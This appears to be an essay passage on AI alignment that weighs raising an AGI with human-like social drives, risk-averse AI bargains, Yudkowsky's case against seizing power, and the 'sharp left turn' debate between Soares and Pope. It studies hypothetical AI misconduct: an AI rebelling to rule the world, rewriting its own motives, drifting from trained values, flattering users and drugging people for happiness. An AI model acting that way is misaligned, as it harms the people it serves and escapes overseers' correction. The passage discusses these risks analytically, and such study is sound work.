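One way to keep an AGI closer to the human range would be to bring it up like a child. In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues argued that reasoning about an AGI as if it were a person, usually a mistake, is appropriate and even crucial if its mind works like a brain. They suggested that drives that promote social contact might be essential both for developing its intelligence and for its friendliness. They proposed giving the AGI such drives and then raising it in a loving human family. Jilk later made a similar case on his own in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*.

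Byrnes agrees that the drives have to come first. He notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly, and in some cases somebody has lost a limb. He thinks a loving family would probably work for an AGI that had the right drives, but doubts that it is necessary or practical. He estimates that an AGI might run a thousand times faster than a brain, and so could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with people would slow this down enormously, and a team that insisted on them might lose to one that did not.

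He suggests that the AGI could learn mostly from videos, which it could watch at high speed. Videos could give it Sympathy Reward, since it would see people being happy or sad, but it would still need some live conversation for Approval Reward, because the people in videos aren't thinking about the AGI. Its programmers could also choose whom it admired.

A brain-like AGI would also continue to learn after its upbringing ended and it was released. Byrnes expects its behaviour to depend more and more on its drives and on what works in the real world, as happens with children who leave home. He still thinks upbringing matters somewhat, because an AGI might do something irreversible, such as rewriting its own motives, before its early training wore off.

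One of Jilk's co-authors has since changed their mind about the approach. They now doubt that anyone will manage to copy human social drives in time. They also argue that people behave well only within a particular kind of society, to which an AGI would not belong.

### Can the drives be separated, and are they enough?

Byrnes thinks different groups of neurons probably handle friends and enemies, which would make it easier to copy one half of the system without the other. One commenter suspects instead that whatever produces friendship also tends to produce enmity, and that the more capable a system is, the more it would resist attempts to separate them. Neither offers experimental evidence on whether the two can be separated.

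A commenter on *Social drives 1* questions whether people sort one another into friends and enemies. They note that a soldier may feel compassion for a wounded opponent, and that people can feel threatened when a close friend outdoes them at something they care about. When another reader raised a similar point, Byrnes answered that people can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and seeing them as an enemy, depending on what they are paying attention to. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any mixture of feelings could result from rapid switching.

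Another commenter doubts that Approval Reward can explain why people punish those who break norms. Ann might criticise a liar to show Ben how much she values honesty, but this works only if Ben already knows that people criticise what they dislike, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that the practice starts with anger. People come to see those who make their lives worse as enemies and want to hurt them. Once everyone notices this pattern, criticism becomes a way to show what one values.

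This reply complicates his plan, because it relies on the hostile drives he would leave out. An AGI without those drives might follow norms but have little urge to enforce them. It could still learn from watching people that criticism wins approval, though, and a weak urge to punish might be an advantage in a very powerful machine.

Byrnes has also considered an AGI that just wants to be a helpful assistant. He expects it to become a flatterer, since most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps telling them that they are wrong.

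A commenter on the 2026 post favours a different alternative, which William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed: make the AI averse to risk. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could buy its cooperation cheaply whatever else it wanted. Byrnes tested the idea on a case in which a superintelligence advises people on how to stop another, hostile AI. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of ruling the world, and otherwise the hostile AI destroys it. If it gives honest advice, people follow the advice and everyone survives with probability $X$, and otherwise the hostile AI again destroys it. Counting destruction as zero, honesty is the better choice for the AI only if

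$$X > \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{u(\text{ruling the world})}{u(\text{surviving with a small payment})}$$

where $u$ is the value the AI places on each outcome. Strong aversion to risk brings the fraction on the right close to 1, but not below it, so people must be more likely than not to accept advice that they may find alarming or hard to understand. The commenter conceded that this was a real flaw, but argued that the AI would cooperate if people simply let it carry out its plans without having to approve them. Byrnes answered that an AI with that much freedom could take whatever it wanted at no risk, so it would have no reason to care about the payment.

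## What the cases share, and how added capability changes each drive

An agent usually relies on a heuristic or drive because it can't observe or work out something that matters, so it responds to a cue instead. The table compares the cases, with two rows for uncalculating cooperation because it has two explanations.

| Case | Limit it makes up for | Cue | When the limit is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
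| Take-the-best | Few examples to learn from | The most valid cue that separates the options | More data or better priors can beat it, but more computation alone may not |
| Simulated bird's recency bonus | Short planning, poor sight, no memory | Time since it last did the same thing in the same place | The bird no longer needs the bonus but still collects it by roaming |
| Aversion and help between siblings | Nobody can see relatedness | Years of living together, or seeing one's mother care for the newborn | Aversion seems to persist, while help partly follows belief |
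| Compassion | Nobody can see suffering directly | Cries, faces, membership of one's own group | Concern can reach distant strangers, but the feeling is also easier to avoid |
| Generosity to strangers | Uncertainty about meeting again | Signs of a lasting relationship, or a shared group | Better forecasts reduce it and longer relationships increase it, if it follows belief |
| Cooperation from habit | Thinking takes time and effort | What usually works in daily life | It ends in one-shot encounters if thinking is also accurate |
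| Cooperation that earns trust | Partners can't see motives | Quick agreement, no questions about the cost | It lasts while partners can tell the difference and can leave |
| Language models in dilemmas | None that evolved | The prompt and the other player's moves | Reasoning mostly serves the goal that training and the prompt set |
| Byrnes's AGI | Programmers can't point to "other people's welfare" inside a mind that learns its own concepts | Faces, voices, eye contact | Nobody has built one |

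Language models fit the pattern worst, because their cooperation did not develop to make up for any limit.

### Four things that can happen

Some shortcuts become unnecessary as an agent becomes more capable. An agent that thinks without effort doesn't need a habit that saves effort, and a bird that can see the worm doesn't need an extra internal reward for searching. A better thinker can stop using a heuristic, but the bird would still have its drive to search.

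Other shortcuts stay useful because the world is still uncertain. Someone with records of only twenty house sales may do well with a simple rule however fast they can calculate. Generosity can stay useful for the same reason, since even a small chance of meeting a stranger again may make a favour worthwhile.

A drive can also persist and misfire because it follows a cue rather than a belief. The aversion in the Taiwanese marriages is the best human example. Help between siblings, however, partly follows belief.

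Finally, good behaviour may lose its outside incentive when others can no longer detect or punish lapses. The evidence is mostly theoretical. In the envelope game, a helper who can secretly check how tempting it is not to help does better by helping only until the temptation is large. But good behaviour can continue without an outside incentive. Some language models kept cooperating in the last round of a game, when nobody could retaliate.

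The same behaviour can have more than one of these outcomes. A generous person who gets better at predicting whom they will meet again may have less reason to help a particular stranger, but still enjoy helping.

### Speed, knowledge, horizons and power

Capability is not one quantity, and its parts can push a drive in opposite directions.

Faster thinking shortens each step of thought but adds no information. It removes the reason for cooperating out of habit, provided the thinking is accurate. It also makes a quick answer useless as a sign of trustworthiness. By itself, it doesn't change a drive, but it lets the agent consider more ways of satisfying it.

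More knowledge changes behaviour that depends on belief. Someone who does a stranger a favour in case the two meet again may stop if they learn they won't, but that knowledge doesn't remove the pleasure of being generous or the taste for sugar.

Longer horizons make relationships more valuable. In the earlier example of the envelope game, increasing the chance of another round from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the relationship's value from 10 to 100. The large temptation of 50 is then no longer worth taking, so partners could trust even a helper who looked inside the envelope.

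More power can undo this. If the helper's new abilities also raised the large temptation from 50 to 1,000, the average temptation would be 101.8, and the helper would do better to betray the partner even without looking. A powerful agent may also gain little from other people's favours and have little to fear from their anger. It can also make its own cues, as people did when they filled the shops with sweets.

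The order in which an agent gains these abilities also matters, as with the bird that could plan without limit but couldn't see the worm.

### Why haven't we evolved that way already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2008) devised a test for proposals to improve on human nature with drugs, gene therapy and the like. If a change would be an improvement, they ask, why have people not already evolved that way? If nobody has a good answer, the change may well have a serious drawback that nobody has noticed. They accept three kinds of answer.

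Trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so spending more energy on thinking would have been a drawback for people who were often short of food. It is hardly a drawback for people with plenty of food.

Another is that natural selection favoured something other than what we value. Many people are glad to have contraception, for example, even though it reduces reproduction.

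The last is that evolution couldn't produce the trait, or hasn't had time. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution can't easily remove it by gradually shrinking it. Useful genes also spread slowly. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

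All three answers apply somewhere in the table. The trade-off behind habitual cooperation changes when thinking becomes easy. Genes could not build a detector for relatedness, but an engineer could give a machine the results of a DNA test. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate a difference in values with an imaginary drug that makes people more compassionate. Evolution could presumably have supplied a similar substance, so greater compassion must have had disadvantages. Compassionate people might have been less able to threaten revenge, or might have spared enemies who later came back. But we may welcome these effects, and they could have been good for the rest of the group even then, so the drug passes the test.

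Byrnes's plan to leave spite out of an AGI looks like a similar case. Spite may have helped people make credible threats, and few of us want a machine that is good at threatening people. However, Bostrom and Sandberg warn that there can be more than one reason why evolution did not make a change. Byrnes suspects that an AGI may need some spite to simulate people accurately, and he traces the punishment of norm-breakers to anger. Spite seems to need the caution that G. K. Chesterton advised for a fence across a road, in a passage quoted in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), which updates the test. Someone who sees no use for the fence should find out what it is for before clearing it away.

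The test is less helpful when the mind itself becomes far more capable. Bostrom and Sandberg consider changing one trait in a person who otherwise stays much the same, but here the drives stay the same while nearly everything else changes.

They do count information as a new resource, though, and give the example of organ transplants. The patient's immune system attacks the new organ as foreign, even when the patient understands that the organ is keeping them alive. That knowledge can't stop the attack directly, but it gives the patient a reason to take a drug that suppresses it. An AGI that could rewrite its own code might similarly override a misfiring drive, provided it had some other motive for doing so.

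### Moral rules for minds that fool themselves

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people need certain moral prohibitions because they can't trust their own brains. He suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that their taking power would benefit everyone, and then to use that power for themselves. If so, a strong feeling that seizing power would be right is poor evidence that it is, and people who know this should refuse to cheat their way to power even for the good of the tribe. Yudkowsky still judges the rule by its consequences, including those of letting unreliable minds make exceptions.

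He would not recommend the rule to a society of AIs that estimated consequences accurately. In his view, the tendency of power to corrupt is a specific biological adaptation that would not appear spontaneously in a well-designed AI. If such an AI decided that it had to kill one person to save five, he would not take this as a sign of a fault, though he would expect a superintelligence to find a better option. Commenters noted that the philosopher R. M. Hare had already described something similar, with an archangel instead of an AI.

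The right rule depends on the direction of the bias. Yudkowsky imagines minds that overestimate the harm they do to others by helping themselves. Such minds would need a rule encouraging self-interest, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

An example with invented numbers shows how accurate a mind would have to be before it could do without the prohibition. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 opportunities to seize power would benefit the tribe. A self-serving person recognises 45 of these but also approves of half the other 950. When seizing power seems right to this person, it is right only 9% of the time. A mind without the bias might recognise the same 45 but wrongly approve of only 38 harmful opportunities, which makes it right 54% of the time. But if each wrongful seizure does ten times as much harm as a rightful one does good, even this mind should follow the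 prohibition. It would do better without the prohibition only if it made at most four such mistakes in 950.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky blames human fallibility and neglects how unpredictable outcomes are. The example supports this objection. Removing a self-serving bias helps a great deal, but a mind without that bias may still need the prohibition because outcomes are uncertain.

Prohibitions also make people easier to trust. A commenter on a 2012 repost of *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* suggests that a tribe that always forbids cheating for power will do better than one that allows it in a good cause. The reasoning is similar in the envelope game, where partners may avoid a helper who weighs each temptation, even if the helper does so accurately. Even an unbiased mind therefore has a reason to follow the rule, but only while others can tell whether it does and can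 respond.

Another commenter asked whether AIs would also face situations in which corrupt behaviour would benefit them. If they did, it would make little difference whether they had evolved the behaviour or worked it out in a millisecond. The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's argument applies only to a single AI in complete control of the world.

An AGI with human social drives might inherit the tendency to be corrupted by power. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought programmers were unlikely to copy this tendency on purpose, but might add something like it by accident. Programmers could do this by adding Approval Reward, because in Byrnes's theory it makes people seek status as well as take pride in being honest.

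Corruption may not require a separate flaw. One commenter observed that doing favours for friends makes a builder a good friend but a politician corrupt. Someone replied that the politician uses public resources, which is true, but power is what gives the politician access to them. If ordinary loyalty becomes corruption once a person has enough power, programmers can't prevent it by finding a faulty part and leaving it out.

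Before an AI could correct the known errors in its reasoning, as some of the commenters expected, it would have to notice them, and by Yudkowsky's account a biased mind experiences its distorted judgements as plain facts about the world. Yudkowsky's exemption might apply to a very accurate mind with none of our motives, but Byrnes's AGI would have many of them by design.

### What contraception tells us about AI

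Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks human evolution should worry AI developers. Natural selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly a creature's success at spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. It gave people drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which used to serve that end fairly well. Soares points out in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that when people became able to understand fitness, they did not start eating or having sex in order to increase it, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

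He expects something similar to happen with AI. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so an AI's abilities should carry over to situations it has never met. He sees nothing comparable that would move its goals towards those its makers intended. So at some point an AI may rapidly become much more capable while losing the good behaviour it learned in training. Soares calls this a *sharp left turn*.

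*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* describes a related argument, in which some who compare AI to evolution stress how hard it would have been to predict that people would come to enjoy ice cream.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks evolution is a poor model of how developers train an AI. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through the brain's rewards and way of learning, and that each person then learned their values from experience. He considers that learning much closer to AI training than evolution is. He roughly estimated that evidence from human learning should get 60% of the weight and evolution only 4%, though he later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

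Pope also argues that evolution could never have made people value fitness, because none of our distant ancestors had the concept. Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that people first thought of natural selection less than two centuries ago. The missing concept explains why people don't pursue fitness itself, but not why they don't pursue something close to it. Early humans surely understood what grandchildren were, yet evolution did not make having as many as possible their main aim.

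A later essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023), adds that modern people grew up with modern inventions and learned their values among them, unlike ancient people suddenly encountering those inventions. In machine-learning terms, ancient and modern people are separate training runs, so the difference between them can't show how one trained system will behave in a new environment. Pope also attributes the sudden rise of human abilities to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned instead of losing it at death. By his rough estimate, culture gathers information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, and he sees no similar untapped advantage in AI training.

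Mowshowitz (2023) replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one episode of human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every other question about AI. By that standard, he says, we would have to reject most arguments from comparable cases. The Taiwanese marriages are also a partial answer to Pope's point about separate training runs, because the couples acquired their aversion and learned the truth within one lifetime, and the aversion persisted.

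Contraception is a less clear-cut example than it seems. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, notes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. Cannell thinks human intelligence has been an evolutionary success, since there are now so many of us.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy, but thinks a designer who installs drives would face a similar problem. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, imagines a demigod called Ev who designed people 100,000 years ago to reproduce successfully. She gave them an ability to learn and some sensible drives, tested them in Africa, and then left. When she returns in 2025, she finds them taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. The people changed their environment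 themselves, and each invention gave them options that Ev had never tested.

Programmers who gave an AGI human-like drives would be in much the same position as Ev, except that they could watch the AGI and intervene. Byrnes adds that technology has so far been better at exploiting our taste for sweet food than at exploiting our social drives, but that virtual friends may change this. An AGI with similar drives could find its own substitutes for human company.

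Soares and Pope both expect some motives to survive a large increase in capability. In Soares's example, people kept their drives after they understood what had produced them. Pope doubts that a person who loves dogs would erase them from existence if given enormous power over the future. Dogs would be safer than reproduction was because the person values dogs themselves, while people valued things that merely tended to accompany reproduction.

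To apply his argument to an AGI with human social drives, Soares would need to show that the AGI had learned to value something that usually accompanies people's welfare, such as smiling faces, rather than the welfare itself. He would also need to show that the AGI could get the smiles without the welfare before anyone could correct it. The simulated birds and the taste for sugar show that this kind of separation is possible, but not that it would happen in an AGI.

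Pope would need to show that the AGI had come to care about people themselves, and that its concern would survive large changes in how it understood them. Batson's electric-shock experiment offers some encouragement, because the students often seemed to want more than an end to their own distress, though none of them had the power to change the world on a large scale.

### Who decides whether a drive has failed?

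Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that evolution wasn't aiming at fitness and had no plan for contraception to defeat. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, accepts that evolution can't want anything, and adds that people wouldn't much care if it did.

Adoption shows why. The psychologist Steven Pinker, introducing *Against Nature*, lists it with contraception and celibacy as a puzzle for anyone who thinks natural selection should make people have as many children as possible. Adoptive parents know the child does not carry their genes, but they respond to the same cues as other parents and love the child anyway. Their love resembles the Taiwanese couples' aversion in this respect. Few adoptive parents would want a pill that limited their affection to blood relatives.

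Soares makes a similar point by asking parents whether they would stop caring about their children if the children moved into silicon bodies and had no genomes. He expects they would not, because their love no longer depends on the genes it once helped to spread.

Whether a drive has failed therefore depends on who is judging it and what they want:

| | Effect on reproduction | For the one with the drive | For others |
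|---|---|---|---|
| Love for an adopted child | Usually no direct benefit | Most parents are glad of it | The child gains a family |
| Aversion in a Taiwanese marriage | Fewer children | Often an unhappy marriage | The husband's parents get fewer grandchildren |
| A tip for a waiter in a foreign town | Probably a tiny loss | Often pleasant | The waiter gains |
| An AGI that drugs people to make them happy | Does not apply | The AGI gets what it wants | A catastrophe |

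Bostrom and Sandberg likewise distinguish what is good for a person from what is good for society. The two are often close for ordinary human drives, but an AGI might be entirely satisfied with a drive that was disastrous for everyone else. Soares fears that an AI would care as little about what we intended for it as we care about what evolution "intended" for us. If so, we could infer nothing about our safety from the AI's approval of its own motives.

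Programmers could still accept the AGI's standard by giving it social drives they were happy with, then defining as good whatever it wanted after learning and reflection. Byrnes discusses this option, which he calls a cop-out, and compares it to leaving the world to the next generation, whose choices we can't predict either. But children inherit human drives without anyone having to work out how to copy those drives, and they grow up among people who can still say no to them.
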